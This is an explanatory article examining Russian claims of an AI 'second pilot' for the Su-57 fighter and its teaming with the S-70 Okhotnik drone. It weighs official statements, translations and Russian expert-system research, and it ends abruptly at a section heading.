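# Russia's Claimed AI "Second Pilot" for the Su-57 Fighter

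## What is the Su-57's "second pilot", and who says it exists?

The Sukhoi Su-57 is a Russian single-seat, twin-engine stealth fighter. Its first prototype, the T-50, flew on 29 January 2010 from Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Russian Far East, and the type entered service more than ten years later. The first production aircraft crashed on a test flight in December 2019. The Russian Ministry of Defence received a later one in November 2020, as the defence publisher Janes reported. The Russian air force has 76 on order, according to *Twin-Seat Sukhoi Su-57D Performs First Flight* by CAST, a Moscow think tank that studies the arms trade.

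"Second pilot", or "electronic second pilot", is a Russian label for onboard software that assists the lone human pilot. Engineers call this kind of software a crew-support system. Officials say it handles routine tasks, such as navigating between waypoints, and gives advice in combat, while the human decides when to release weapons. Since 2025, officials have usually called it AI.

The argument for a "second pilot" is that the Su-57 has only one seat, so its pilot must do work that a two-person crew could divide. That work includes handling data from the aircraft's own sensors and from other aircraft, and the Su-57 is supposed to attack targets in the air, on the ground and at sea. In February 2021 Rostec, the state conglomerate behind the aircraft, said part of the difficulty was that the cockpit has too little room to display everything at once. DefenseMirror's *Russian Su 57 Jet Flies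 Itself Pilot Focuses on Combat* reported that Rostec's solution was to change what the displays show with each phase of the mission. Mikhail Strelets, who runs the Sukhoi Design Bureau, has said that one person cannot physically process all the information the aircraft gathers. This is a good reason to want an assistant, but it isn't evidence that a working one exists.

### Who makes the claim

The Sukhoi Design Bureau, which designs the Su-57, is part of the United Aircraft Corporation (UAC), the state aircraft maker. UAC and Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter that sells the fighter abroad, both belong to Rostec.

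An AI assistant is useful to Sukhoi, UAC, Rosoboronexport and Rostec in somewhat different ways. It helps Sukhoi, the design bureau, to show that an airframe from 2010 still has a future. Strelets said in 2025 that Sukhoi had conceived the Su-57 for at least 50 years of service, with new technology added over time, according to Air Data News' *Sukhoi plans to test sixth generation technologies with Su-57D*. UAC wants customers besides the Russian air force. India, its partner in a planned derivative of the fighter, left that project in 2018. When the two-seat Su-57D first flew in May 2026, UAC's chief executive, Vadim Badekha, said he expected "significant" export orders for it, Janes reported. Rosoboronexport has had an export model to sell since 2019, when it unveiled the Su-57E at an airshow near Moscow (Udoshi 2019, *MAKS 2019*). Rostec benefits from all of this as the parent company.

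Most of the people who vouch for the second pilot work for the companies that build or sell the Su-57, or for the government that owns those companies. None are squadron pilots or their commanders. The closest to a user is an unnamed Air Force official who spoke in 2010.

### The "electronic pilot" of 2010

On the day of the first flight, Sukhoi issued a press release, which survives in a rough machine translation titled *Sukhoi began flight tests of long-term aviation system frontline aircraft (PAK FA)*. PAK FA was the name of the development programme. Sukhoi said the aircraft's new avionics (onboard electronics) included an "e-pilot" function and left the human pilot freer to concentrate on tactics. The Engineer's *Russia tests stealth combat aircraft* described this to British readers as "electronic pilot" functionality. In 2011 Sukhoi used nearly the same sentence to mark the programme's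 hundredth test flight, and DefenceTalk carried that text as *Advanced Tactical Frontline Fighter PAK FA Aircraft Have Performed 100 Flights*.

Accounts from 2010 disagree on whether the fighter already had the electronic pilot. Sukhoi wrote that the aircraft was "equipped" with these avionics. ATO.ru's *Russian Stealth*, a Russian trade report published a few weeks after the flight, said the avionics "will integrate" the electronic pilot. It also said the prototype probably carried only the minimum equipment for early flight tests, since the avionics were still in development. The second account is much more believable. Fifteen years later, claims about the system again shift between "has" and "will have".

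ATO.ru also quoted the Air Force official as saying that one of the aircraft's main features was "[artificial] intelligence". He explained that the onboard equipment could help the pilot with the most difficult tasks. The square brackets are in the original, so he seems to have said only "intelligence", with an editor or translator adding "artificial". Either way, the aircraft was associated with AI before the 2012 neural-network results that set off the current boom.

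In April 2017, UAC's corporate magazine announced flight tests of a new central computer. Aviation Today's *UAC's Sukhoi Begins Flight Tests of Baguette Replacement for PAK FA* (2017) explained that it would replace a system from 2004, and Ruaviation's *Advanced computer system for PAK FA can perform the role of navigator* (2017) said it could act as electronic pilot, navigator and flight engineer. UAC's magazine put the onboard software at more than four million lines of code. It also acknowledged that Sukhoi still had to add a number of complex modes for controlling the aircraft, seven years after the release that described the fighter as "equipped".

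By January 2020, the tenth anniversary of the Su-57's first flight, UAC had switched to the phrase "controlled automation and intelligent crew support", which appears in dfnc.ru's *10th anniversary of the Su-57 maiden flight*. That May, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported a bolder claim from an anonymous source, who said that a Su-57 was flying in an unmanned mode with a pilot aboard only to monitor the systems. Protothema's *Russia's Su-57 Stealth fighter could soon have a robot in the cockpit* (2020) repeated the claim but advised readers to treat it with skepticism, which seems right for a single unnamed source.

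The fullest official description from these years appeared in UAC's magazine in February 2021. Nikita Dorofeyev, head of the cockpit department at the Sukhoi Design Bureau, said that "theoretically" the pilot need not fly the aircraft between take-off and the approach to landing. The pilot could instead search for and attack targets, and Sukhoi had automated much of that work too. According to the magazine, this automation made a one-seat multirole fighter possible. Air Recognition (2021) published the summary by TASS, the Russian state news agency, which does not mention artificial intelligence. It describes automation and "intellectual support", and uses "electronic second pilot" as a nickname for the onboard computer. By 2025, the term had come to mean an AI module instead of this computer.

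### How "intellectual support" became AI

Part of that move came from translation. An upgraded Su-57 flew for 56 minutes on 21 October 2022, and UAC said in a short statement that the aircraft was testing extended onboard equipment and a form of crew support. Three English versions of the statement name this support differently. In *Su-57 Prototype Flies With New Upgrades*, the Aviation Week journalist Trimble quoted it as "intelligent crew support" and remarked that UAC had given few details. TASS's *Russia's upgraded Su-57 fifth-generation fighter performs debut flight* has "the crew's AI support". A second TASS text, carried by Army Recognition as *Russian upgraded fifth-generation Su-57 fighter performs maiden flight* (2022), has "crew intellectual support". In the background paragraphs of one TASS version, the "Su-57 AI system" assumes some of the pilot's functions, while in the other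 the "intellectual support system" does.

The original Russian word is almost certainly *intellektualny*, an adjective that can mean intellectual, intelligent or, of machines, smart. Rostec still uses the word. Mamrov's *Истребитель пятого поколения Су-57 способен управлять роем беспилотников* reports that in June 2026 the company called the Su-57 a "highly intelligent aircraft" (*vysokointellektualny*) with an advanced onboard computer. The adjective could describe a computer running ordinary automation, meaning fixed rules and control laws that engineers write in advance, or one using machine learning, where the software's behaviour comes from fitting it to data. An English reader of the first TASS text would have concluded that Russia was testing AI on the Su-57 five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while a reader of the second would have had no reason to think so.

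Rostec has also applied the AI label loosely to other equipment on the aircraft. Airforce Technology describes an "AI-powered" communications suite for the Su-57 whose features include noise-immune coding and the interleaving of symbols, both long-established techniques in digital radio. The suite is a separate product, so it is not evidence for or against the existence of an assistant for the pilot.

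### May 2025: testing, integrating, integrated

The claim reached a wide audience in May 2025, when Strelets announced that the Sukhoi Design Bureau had been testing Su-57s with artificial intelligence for several months. He said the AI, "as a second pilot", could keep the aircraft from stalling even if the human let go of the stick, and could advise on which target mattered most. In the near future, he said, it would "be able to take over everything". *Su-57 fighter jet with artificial intelligence begins testing*, an English-language page on the Russian technology site www1.ru, reports his remarks without naming the interviewer or the occasion. The exact words deserve some caution, given what happened to UAC's statement in 2022, but the remarks make it clear enough that Sukhoi was testing something and had not finished.

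On 20 May 2025, a Rosoboronexport official spoke to Janes at LIMA, an arms and aerospace show in Langkawi, Malaysia. *LIMA 2025* (Kadidal, 2025) reported the conversation along with comments from a source in UAC. A day later, TASS's *Russia's Rosoboronexport to promote AI-based fighter jet system for foreign buyers* quoted the exporter's press office. By 23 May, the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards had an entry on the claim, *AI Co-Pilot Integrated into Russian Su-57 Stealth Fighter* (2025). The three accounts differ on several points.

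| | Kadidal | TASS | OECD summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the work | UAC "is integrating" the system | UAC "has integrated" the module | UAC and Rosoboronexport "have embedded" it |
| Tests | The official could not comment | No mention | No mention |
| Who describes the routine tasks | A UAC source | The Rosoboronexport official | Nobody named |
| Age of the idea | Planned "from the early days of the programme" | No mention | No mention |

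"Is integrating", the Janes wording, describes unfinished work, while "has integrated" describes finished work. The opening line of the TASS report goes further, describing a system "integrated into Russian Su-57 fifth-generation fighter jets", in the plural, as if the whole fleet had it. The choice of verb is weak evidence, since the Janes headline, "Russia integrates", could mean either, and a company can truthfully say it has integrated software that runs on one test aircraft. But there are two other reasons to prefer the Janes version. It notes the official's silence about tests, an awkward detail that TASS left out, and it fits what Sukhoi's own chief designer said the same month.

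The TASS report does not amount to a second confirmation. In the Janes report, the Rosoboronexport official talks about tips for the pilot and about export, while the UAC source supplies nearly everything else: the waypoint navigation, human control of the weapons, and the remark that experienced pilots may need little of the AI. TASS attributes all of this to the Rosoboronexport official, in nearly the same words. Most likely, both reports drew on the same talking points.

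The OECD entry is even weaker evidence. Its summary is tagged "AI generated", and the page carries a warning against treating its contents as the OECD's view. Below the summary, the page lists press articles about a "Su-57M" from 18 to 21 May, mostly Iranian and Indian. One Indian headline of 20 May reported a Sukhoi fighter flying "for first time" with the new technology, on the same day that the official in Langkawi could not comment on tests. By 25 May, *Russia equips SU-57 aircraft with AI 'copilot'* (2025), from the Indian agency UNI, was calling the system a "virtual second pilot" and a significant step forward in aerial combat technology. The wording had become much firmer in five days, but none of these reports gave a test result or a delivery date.

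The system "will" be offered abroad, and how far pilots rely on it is "all up to the customer", according to the UAC source. The official did not say whether a foreign buyer would get the same software as the Russian air force. In December 2025, Rostec stated in *The Su-57 Made Its First Flight with the Product 177* (2025) that the Su-57 "is already being exported", but that statement is about the aircraft and leaves open whether the assistant is exported with it.

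### Old name, new software?

UAC's source told Janes that the company "had planned to implement" a second electronic pilot from the early days. This fits ATO.ru's account, in which the function was still to come, better than the 2010 press release, which described it as already on board. In www1.ru's *Emphasis on AI will help sales* (2025), however, the military commentator Peter Suciu treats the virtual pilot as a key component since the early version of the fighter, and finds it unclear how UAC has upgraded the hardware and software since.

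The age of the label is consistent with two explanations. UAC may have taken automation it had been building since 2010 and renamed it once AI became a selling point. Or Sukhoi's programmers may have written new software, perhaps using machine learning, and given it a familiar name. Strelets's remarks fit the second explanation better. He said the tests took place in the preceding months, and he described software ranging from the operating system to complex programs, "including those with AI elements". The word "elements" suggests that some of the programs use AI and the rest are conventional code. Strelets is in charge of the product, however, so his account is not independent. Given the label's age, a new mention of the "second pilot" is not by itself evidence of a new capability, though Sukhoi may still have built one.

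This ambiguity matters most for the strongest statement of the period, which First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov made in November 2025 at the Dubai Airshow, where Russia was exhibiting the Su-57. He said that artificial intelligence was "already an integral part" of quick decision-making by the pilot, especially when flying in a group, and argued that one person cannot make decisions and control both the aircraft and its weapons at the same time (www1.ru, 2025, in English). If Manturov meant the software that Strelets had been testing in May, it had gone from trials to an integral part of the aircraft in about six months, and he cited no delivery, unit or software version as evidence. If he meant the automation that UAC had been advertising since 2010, he may well have been right, but the claim was not new. In August 2026 Strelets was still listing combat AI among the technologies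 that Sukhoi intended to test on the two-seat Su-57D.

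## What is the assistant said to do, and how much of it needs AI?

In May 2025, Strelets and a UAC source named seven functions for the assistant. The UAC source, who spoke to Kadidal, listed three: flying between waypoints, managing the aircraft's systems, and adjusting the amount of help to the pilot's experience. Strelets, as reported by www1.ru, listed the other four: preventing a stall when the pilot drops the control stick, ranking targets, advising how to reach the right place at the right time, and helping in an emergency.

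Calling all of this "AI" blurs two distinctions. Software can carry out a task itself, such as steering, or only advise the pilot. It can also use machine learning or be ordinary automation. Engineers can build advisory software entirely from written rules, and the published Russian designs mostly work that way.

| Claimed function | Ordinary way to do it | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|
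| Flying between waypoints | Autopilot | Very little |
| Managing aircraft systems | Limits on sensor readings, written procedures | Earlier warning of a failing part |
| Preventing a stall | Limits in the flight-control software | Very little |
| Ranking targets | A formula using distance, speed and type | Recognising what the target is |
| Arriving on time | Route optimisation | Predicting how an opponent will move |
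| Helping in an emergency | Checklists written as rules | Diagnosing faults that nobody foresaw |
| Adjusting to experience | A setting | Adapting to one pilot's habits |

None of the seven tasks needs machine learning. Sukhoi may well use it for some of them, but the list alone isn't evidence that it does.

### Flying the aircraft

An autopilot can fly between waypoints, as airliners have done for decades. The software calculates how far the aircraft is from the line to the next waypoint and banks the aircraft to close the gap. It repeats this many times a second and switches to the following waypoint when the aircraft gets close enough.

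Managing systems means watching the fuel, hydraulics, electrical power and engines. Software can do most of this using preset limits. For example, if the pressure in a hydraulic circuit falls below a set value, the software closes a valve and warns the pilot. Older airliners carried a flight engineer for this work, until computers took over most of it. Machine learning could help to predict a pump failure from small changes in readings that are all still within their limits.

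The dropped stick is the most striking of Strelets's examples, though probably the least new. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow over its upper surface breaks away. In a modern fighter, the stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and blocks any command that would take the angle past a set limit. When the pilot lets go, the command returns to neutral and the computer holds the aircraft steady, though it may also have to lower the nose or add thrust before the speed drops too far. Sukhoi's Su-27, which the Su-57 is meant to replace, already had a limiter on this angle in the 1980s.

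Ordinary control software can still fail. Altair's *Rozbił się pierwszy seryjny Su-57* (2019), a Polish report on the crash of the first production Su-57, says the pilot was about 110 km from his airfield when he radioed that he had technical problems. He could not regain control and ejected. According to Altair's unofficial information, the problem was in the control system. Engineers are wary of using learned software in aircraft control systems because they find it hard to prove how it will behave in every possible condition.

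Calculating the speed needed to reach a position on time is simple arithmetic. An aircraft that must cover 150 km in ten minutes has to average 250 metres per second. Choosing a route is harder when the straight line passes over a radar or uses too much fuel. The usual method is to divide the map into cells, give each cell a penalty for time, fuel and exposure to radar, and have a computer search for the path with the lowest total. That is a large calculation, but programmers knew how to do it long before the current AI boom. Machine learning would be more useful for guessing where an opponent will be in ten minutes.

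Russia has a public example of emergency assistance in another fighter, the MiG-35. Dmitry Selivanov, a test pilot at the aircraft's maker, told the news agency Sputnik that it already had a calm female voice, which he called Rita, to make recommendations to the pilot. According to Ednews's version of the interview, an expert system to direct the pilot in difficult situations was still in development. An expert system is software that applies rules collected from human specialists, so it can go through an engine-fire checklist without learning anything from data. It is weakest when two faults combine in a way its developers never considered.

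The UAC source left the choice to the customer, so the adjustment to experience may be only a setting rather than software that studies each pilot and adapts.

### The computer behind the functions

The most detailed account of the hardware dates from 2018, when engineers from Sukhoi and KRET, a Russian avionics maker, answered emailed questions from Avionics International. They described the central computer from UAC's 2017 announcement, which combines the roles of electronic pilot, navigator and flight engineer. It controls all the aircraft's systems, including the weapons. Before each flight, staff load a program with intelligence data, the target's coordinates and information about its weapons. They can also change the program during the mission.

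The computer uses Russian multi-core chips and a real-time operating system, which must respond within fixed time limits. The engineers repeated the 2017 figure of over 4 million lines of code. Fibre-optic links carry almost 8 gigabits per second, compared with 10 to 100 megabits for traditional copper cable. If one computer fails, the system automatically switches to another unit.

These numbers are poor evidence about AI. Four million lines measures how much code programmers wrote, but a learned model consists mostly of numerical settings and may need little code to run. Fast links help any software that handles a lot of sensor data. The engineers spoke of "intellectual support" for the pilot but did not mention machine learning or neural networks.

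Dmitry Gribov, the chief designer of the avionics, said that his team, unlike the American designers of the F-22 and F-35, had decided against loading the main computer with all the primary data. The computer processes only the "upper part". Presumably the radar and other sensors process the raw data first and pass on a summary, such as the position and speed of each aircraft they detect. If so, any machine learning that worked on raw radar signals would be in the sensors and not in the "second pilot" that officials describe.

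### Ranking targets

A very short rule can rank targets, although this sounds the most like AI of the seven functions. Suppose aircraft A is 80 km away and closing at 600 metres per second, while aircraft B is 60 km away and closing at 300 metres per second. Each becomes a threat once it is within 30 km. A must cover 50 km to get that close, which takes about 83 seconds, and B must cover 30 km, which takes 100 seconds. A fixed rule that ranks the earlier arrival first will put A above B, even though B is nearer. A busy pilot glancing at a display might easily choose B, so the advice is useful, but the rule involves no machine learning.

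The 30 km figure is the difficult part because it rests on an assumption about the missiles that A and B carry. If both were dangerous at 50 km instead, A would take 50 seconds to reach that distance and B only about 33, so B would come first. The order changes at exactly 40 km, which both would reach in about 67 seconds. How well a rule like this works therefore depends on how good the software's information is about what the other aircraft are.

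The case for machine learning is stronger in identification. The traditional method compares a radar signal with a stored library of known types. A classifier trained on recorded signals or images may recognise an aircraft from an angle or in conditions that match no entry in the library, but training it requires many labelled recordings of foreign aircraft, which are hard to get. In 2018 the Sukhoi engineers said that the central computer could recognise targets automatically, but did not explain how. The target data that staff load before a flight would suit a library, but Sukhoi could be using both methods.

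### The Russian tradition of rule-based advisers

Russian researchers have published papers on onboard advisers since well before the Su-57 flew. The papers below give a good idea of what "intellectual support" for a pilot can mean in Russia, but none of them describes the Su-57's software, and Sukhoi may have taken a different approach.

The central figure is B. E. Fedunov of GosNIIAS, the State Research Institute of Aviation Systems in Moscow. *On-Board Operative Adviced Expert Systems for One-Seat Aircrafts*, which Fedunov presented at a 1998 aeronautics congress in Melbourne, proposed building an adviser for single-seat aircraft from if-then rules and mathematical models of important events. The first Su-57 prototype flew more than eleven years later.

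A later paper by Fedunov, *The On-Board Operative Advisory Expert Systems for Anthropocentric Object*, explains how such an adviser works. Staff load information about the mission before the flight. In the air, the software uses the sensors and cockpit controls to work out which of a set of typical situations the crew is in, and displays a recommendation with a brief explanation. The crew can ignore it without telling the system, which must base its next recommendation on what the crew did. A recorder logs every ignored recommendation for analysis after the flight.

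Fedunov described three ways to arrive at a recommendation. The simplest uses if-then rules. Another scores each option on several criteria and weights the criteria by importance, so that the total for option *i* is

R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> S<sub>i</sub>(K<sub>j</sub>) × S<sub>j</sub>

where S<sub>i</sub>(K<sub>j</sub>) is the option's score on criterion *j* and S<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that criterion. The option with the highest total becomes the advice. The third method looks for the past case that best fits the present situation. This comes closest to learning from data, but experts still had to help compile the cases, and Fedunov wrote that researchers had studied it only in theory.

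He and N. D. Yunevich later applied the weighted method to air combat. *Оперативный способ решения задач многокритериального выбора альтернативы в базах знаний* (Fedunov and Yunevich, 2021) describes a commander whose fighters are escorting strike aircraft when enemy fighters appear. The software generates possible ways to divide the enemy among the escorts, simulates each one, scores the results and recommends the best. The commander can change which criteria matter most with no more than two hand movements. If he marks one of three criteria as the most important, it gets a weight of 0.611 and the others get 0.194 each. The algorithms stay fixed throughout the mission.

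The journal printed this paper under the heading "Artificial intelligence". Calling expert systems AI is an old usage and not peculiar to Russia. The abstract of *Perspective on Intelligent Avionics*, an English-language paper on overloaded fighter pilots, also treats expert systems as a field of AI. So a Russian official who says that the Su-57 has AI could be describing software that has never learned from data and still be using the term correctly by the standards of his country's engineers.

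In *Бортовая оперативно советующая экспертная система дальнего воздушного боя один на один*, Arkhipova simulated a rule-based adviser for a long-range duel between two fighters. Its rules are easy to follow. For example, it classifies the situation as "attack" if no enemy missile is on its way, the opponent is within launch range and the pilot has missiles left. To choose when to fire, the software picks the launch distance that gives the best outcome if the opponent makes the most damaging reply. The pilot presses a button to accept the advice.

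Arkhipova measured success as the chance of shooting down the opponent minus the chance of being shot down. For one pair of tactics, the adviser raised this figure from between 0.02 and 0.04 to between 0.17 and 0.34. This large improvement came from a simulation in which each fighter could fire only one missile and the pilot always followed the advice. Arkhipova did not explain how the unaided pilot decided when to fire. She wrote that the work would contribute to software for modern fighters but did not name any aircraft.

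GosNIIAS has also tested an adviser with a professional pilot, though in a simulator of the MS-21, a Russian airliner. *Tactical-level on-board intelligent systems during the phases of aircraft landing* (Kokontseva, Fedunov and Yunevich, 2025) reports that a demonstration version for the last phases of landing passed these research tests. The idea of replacing a crew member has also spread to civil aviation. In *Artificial intelligence is at the helm* (2024), SUAI, a St Petersburg aerospace university working with GosNIIAS, promised that an onboard computing network would be able to replace the co-pilot "if necessary".

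### Who releases the weapons?

The UAC source said that weapon release stays with the human, but in the same month Strelets predicted that the AI would soon be able to "take over everything". Neither man explained further, but the statements are compatible if Strelets meant everything involved in flying the aircraft, or if he was talking about what the software could do and the UAC source about what Russia will let it do. If "everything" includes weapons, human control over their release is a policy that the air force or a foreign customer could change.

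Software can also do much of the work of an attack in which a human releases the weapon. In Fedunov and Yunevich's model, the autopilot flies the attack and an "onboard computer algorithm + pilot" system handles the launch. In such an arrangement, the pilot may press the button after software has chosen the target, flown the approach and calculated the moment to fire. Manturov's argument in Dubai also suggests a role for software in controlling the weapons, which he counted among the tasks that are too much for one person, as www1.ru (2025) reported.

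Sukhoi's later statements have been more modest. In August 2026, fifteen months after his prediction, Strelets told the Russian television channel Zvezda that his bureau was still creating its combat AI. Air Data News described combat AI as going beyond what the current Su-57 carries. If that is right, the assistant in today's single-seat aircraft is simpler. Sergei Bogdan, Sukhoi's chief test pilot, told Zvezda that month that drones would gradually take on individual tasks as helpers to humans. That is far less than "everything", though he was not talking about the cockpit assistant.

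### The AI radio

The Su-57's communications suite is also labeled as AI. Polyot, a company in Rostec's Ruselectronics holding, developed a digital communications system for fifth-generation aircraft, and the patent won a gold medal at a Moscow inventions fair in 2023. Rostec described it as a cognitive radio, meaning one that senses interference and adapts its transmissions to it. The system also reorders the symbols in each message before sending them. A burst of jamming then damages symbols scattered across the message instead of a whole block, and an error-correcting code can repair them.

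Rostec listed "artificial intelligence technologies" among the means of making transmission reliable, without saying what they do. Machine learning could plausibly help a radio to recognise types of jamming and choose a frequency, but a designer could also write rules for that. It is also unclear whether the system has been installed. Polyot's director told Airforce Technology that the new equipment was "planned for implementation" in the Su-57's S-111 communications system. In August 2023, www1.ru's *Russian Su-57 fighter received the latest digital communication complex* reported an announcement by Ruselectronics that a Polyot system, apparently the same one, was already on the aircraft.

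### What Sukhoi has not disclosed

Sukhoi has not published the assistant's algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which of the seven functions use the "AI elements" that Strelets mentioned. If any of them use a machine-learning classifier that Sukhoi trained on simulated radar signals, or on Russian aircraft standing in for foreign ones, it could do well in tests but badly against a real F-35. Sukhoi has also not given error rates, such as how often the assistant ranks the wrong target first or reports a false emergency.

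It also has not described any trial comparing pilots flying with and without the assistant. Russian specialists know how to assess such systems. *Particularities of the efficiency estimation of the on-board operative advising expert systems* (Fedunov, 2015) addresses this problem, using an aircraft as its example. Sukhoi's engineers have not published how often test pilots reject the assistant's advice, though they already know this if they log ignored advice as Fedunov recommended.

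## What has been shown of the Su-57 working with the Okhotnik drone?

Outsiders can check more of the Su-57's work with drones than of its cockpit assistant, because some of the drone work was filmed. The drone is the S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a jet-powered flying wing about the size of a fighter. It weighs roughly 20 tonnes and first flew on 3 August 2019. Russian officials want it to share missions with the Su-57, an arrangement called crewed-uncrewed teaming.

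That term covers very different achievements, from two aircraft flying side by side to one crew directing a group of drones while an enemy jams the radio, so it helps to split them into four steps.

| Step | What happens | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Formation flying | The fighter and the drone fly together | Each aircraft's own controls; no link between them |
| Sharing sensor data | The drone sends the fighter what it detects | A datalink, and agreement on time and position |
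| Assigning tasks | The pilot gives the drone a job, such as searching an area | Drone software that turns an order into a flight path |
| Directing several drones under jamming | One crew manages a group whose radio links keep failing | Drones that divide the work and behave safely when cut off |

Formation flying provides little evidence about the other steps, because the drone can follow a route that engineers loaded before take-off while the fighter's pilot does all the adjusting.

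Sharing data is much harder. Suppose a drone flies 100 km ahead of the fighter and its radar reaches 150 km. The pilot could see 250 km ahead with his own radar switched off, so that it doesn't give him away. But if the drone misjudges its heading by one degree, it will misplace a target at the edge of its radar's reach by about 2.6 km. If the data take two seconds to arrive, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second will have moved another 600 metres. Errors like these may not matter on a map display, but they matter a lot for aiming a missile.

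A pilot could in principle steer the drone by remote control, but he would then be flying two aircraft at once. Teaming with a drone helps a lone pilot only if he can give it a short order and leave the flying to its software.

Jamming makes all of this less reliable, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a drone is 100 km from its operator and 20 km from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jamming arrives 25 times as strong as the operator's signal. Directional antennas and frequency changes can offset some of this. Even so, a combat drone needs instructions for what to do if it loses its link, such as turning back, and in a group the other drones need a way to take over its job.

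### The joint flight of September 2019

The Russian Ministry of Defence announced the first joint flight on 27 September 2019, eight weeks after the drone's maiden flight. It said the flight lasted more than 30 minutes and the Okhotnik flew in "automated mode". It also said the drone would "broaden the fighter's radar coverage" and find targets for its air-launched weapons.

The video showed only the formation flying. The American defence news site TWZ noted in *Watch Russia's S-70 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Fly With An Su-57* (2019) that it was unclear whether the two aircraft were networked in any way. The phrase "automated mode" would also describe a drone following a preloaded route. The ministry did link the flight to its work on teaming, and the aircraft may have exchanged data, which would not be visible in a video.

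TWZ noticed two details that suggest the test was fairly basic. The Okhotnik still had the air-data probes it carried on its first flight to measure airspeed and airflow. The Su-57 also did not appear to be the one that observers suspected Sukhoi had fitted out to work with the drone, which has silhouettes of both aircraft painted on its tail.

TWZ was less careful in *Russia's New Two-Seat Su-57 Felon Takes Its First Flight* (2026), which said that Russia had already experimented with "linking" the Okhotnik to Su-57 prototypes and illustrated this with the 2019 video. The video is not evidence of a link test, though there may have been later ones.

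The Okhotnik also practised with weapons. *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (The Aviationist, 2024) lists simulated air-to-air missile tests that RIA Novosti reported in December 2020, a first drop of unguided bombs reported the next month, and guided missile firings reported in May 2022. These tests are relevant to the drone's role as a weapon carrier. But nothing in the reports indicates that a Su-57 pilot chose the targets or gave the order to fire, so they aren't evidence of a Su-57 assigning tasks to the drone.

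### The loss near Kostiantynivka

On 5 October 2024, people near the front line in eastern Ukraine filmed two white vapour trails high above the city of Kostiantynivka. An object left one trail and accelerated towards the other, and an orange flash appeared where they met. The wreckage came down in Ukrainian-controlled territory about 20 km from the front line, and photographs of it confirmed that the destroyed aircraft was an S-70.

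The aircraft that fired was probably a Su-57. Most sources said so at the time, and Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel with close ties to Russian aircrews, referred to a "Su-57 escort". But Jennings cautioned in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for Janes, that the video was not enough to identify the type of aircraft.

There are several explanations for why a Russian fighter would destroy a Russian drone:

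- **Loss of control.** Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. This is an inference from the video and the location. Russian and Ukrainian social media accounts made the same claim, and The Aviationist could not verify it.
- **A malfunction on a test flight.** Unnamed defence ministry officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned and that the accompanying fighter shot it down for safety reasons.
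- **Keeping it out of Ukrainian hands.** In *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, the BBC reported the assumption that the Russians destroyed the drone because it was flying into a Ukrainian air defence zone. This explains the decision to fire but not what went wrong beforehand.

The second explanation looks weaker because the wreckage included what appeared to be the nose of a glide bomb, an unpowered bomb with wings. Jennings took the munitions as a sign that the drone was on a combat mission. That seems likely, but the flight could also have been a test. The BBC thought it might have been one of the first attempts to test the Okhotnik in combat conditions. Even if the officials were wrong about the flight's purpose, they may have been right that a malfunction caused the loss of control.

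Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, suggested that the fighter may have relayed a signal from a ground base to extend the drone's reach. Distance alone is a weak reason to use a relay, because a drone at an altitude of 10 km has a direct line of sight to ground antennas roughly 400 km away, and a fighter close behind it would not extend that range. Resisting jamming is a better reason, because a transmitter on a fighter 5 km away would reach the drone with 16 times the strength of an equally powerful jammer 20 km away. The fighter could also have been simply an escort, there to watch a prototype and destroy it if necessary.

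On the scale of teaming, this is formation flying in a war zone, provided the fighter was a Su-57. The pilot would presumably have ordered the drone to turn back before firing a missile at it if he could. Either the fighter had no means of commanding the drone, the link failed, or the drone was too badly broken to obey. Only a failed link would be evidence about teaming under jamming, and it would count against the Okhotnik, which should have turned for home by itself.

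Khrapchynskyi hoped the wreckage would show whether the Okhotnik had its own radar to find targets or only carried weapons with coordinates loaded in advance. The answer matters for the ministry's 2019 claim, because a drone without a radar cannot extend a fighter's radar coverage. He also noticed that the engine nozzle was round, which makes the drone easier for radar to detect. A drone meant to fly ahead of the Su-57 into defended airspace needs to be harder to detect.

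### Where are the production drones?

Officials have at different times promised production Okhotniks for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first forecast, in August 2019, was the most cautious. The office of Yuri Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, said armed tests would take place in 2023 and 2024 and serial production would begin in 2025.

The armed tests took place early, and officials promised earlier deliveries. In April 2021 Andrey Yelchaninov, of the Russian Military-Industrial Commission, said that the air force would receive its first production-standard drone by 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Russia looks ahead to 2024 for Okhotnik rollout*. In May 2022 Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, brought the date forward again, saying that serial production and deliveries to the ministry would both start in 2023 (FlightGlobal, 2022). He added that a new ground control post was in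 development, so he expected at least some of the drone's operators to be on the ground rather than in a Su-57.

By January 2024 the production date had slipped. Forecast International's *Russian Stealth Combat Drone Nearing Production* (2024) reported that Sergei Semka, vice-governor of the Novosibirsk region, where the factory is, said production should start in the second half of that year. But Air Recognition (2024) understood him to mean that the last state trials would end in the second half of 2024 and production could begin in 2025.

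Vladimir Artyakov, a deputy head of Rostec, described a less advanced project when he told RIA Novosti that the Okhotnik was in preliminary testing, with several prototypes flying, and that the factory was "preparing to manufacture a pilot batch". In Russia, preliminary tests come before state trials. The National Interest quoted him in *Russia's New S-70 Okhotnik Stealth Drone Might Actually Happen* but reported that the pilot batch was already in production, which he had not said.

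One Okhotnik prototype was flying in April 2021, and three more were planned. After one was lost in October 2024, the BBC reported that four had been built, which would leave three. It suggested that the destroyed drone may have been the most advanced, but the drone's round nozzle is a reason to doubt this. Sukhoi had by then redesigned the exhaust with a flattened shape to make the Okhotnik stealthier.

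The Okhotnik most likely remains a development programme in late 2026. None of these officials announced the delivery of a production drone, and in July 2026 the defence publication Großwald rewrote its article *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik* because the production timeline had been too optimistic. Secret deliveries of a few drones are possible but seem unlikely, because UAC publicised a batch of improved Su-57s in February 2026, as CAST noted, and would have every reason to publicise the first production Okhotnik too. The defence ministry reportedly planned in 2021 to attach Okhotniks to Su-57 squadrons, but that plan cannot have gone far with three prototypes.

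### A second seat

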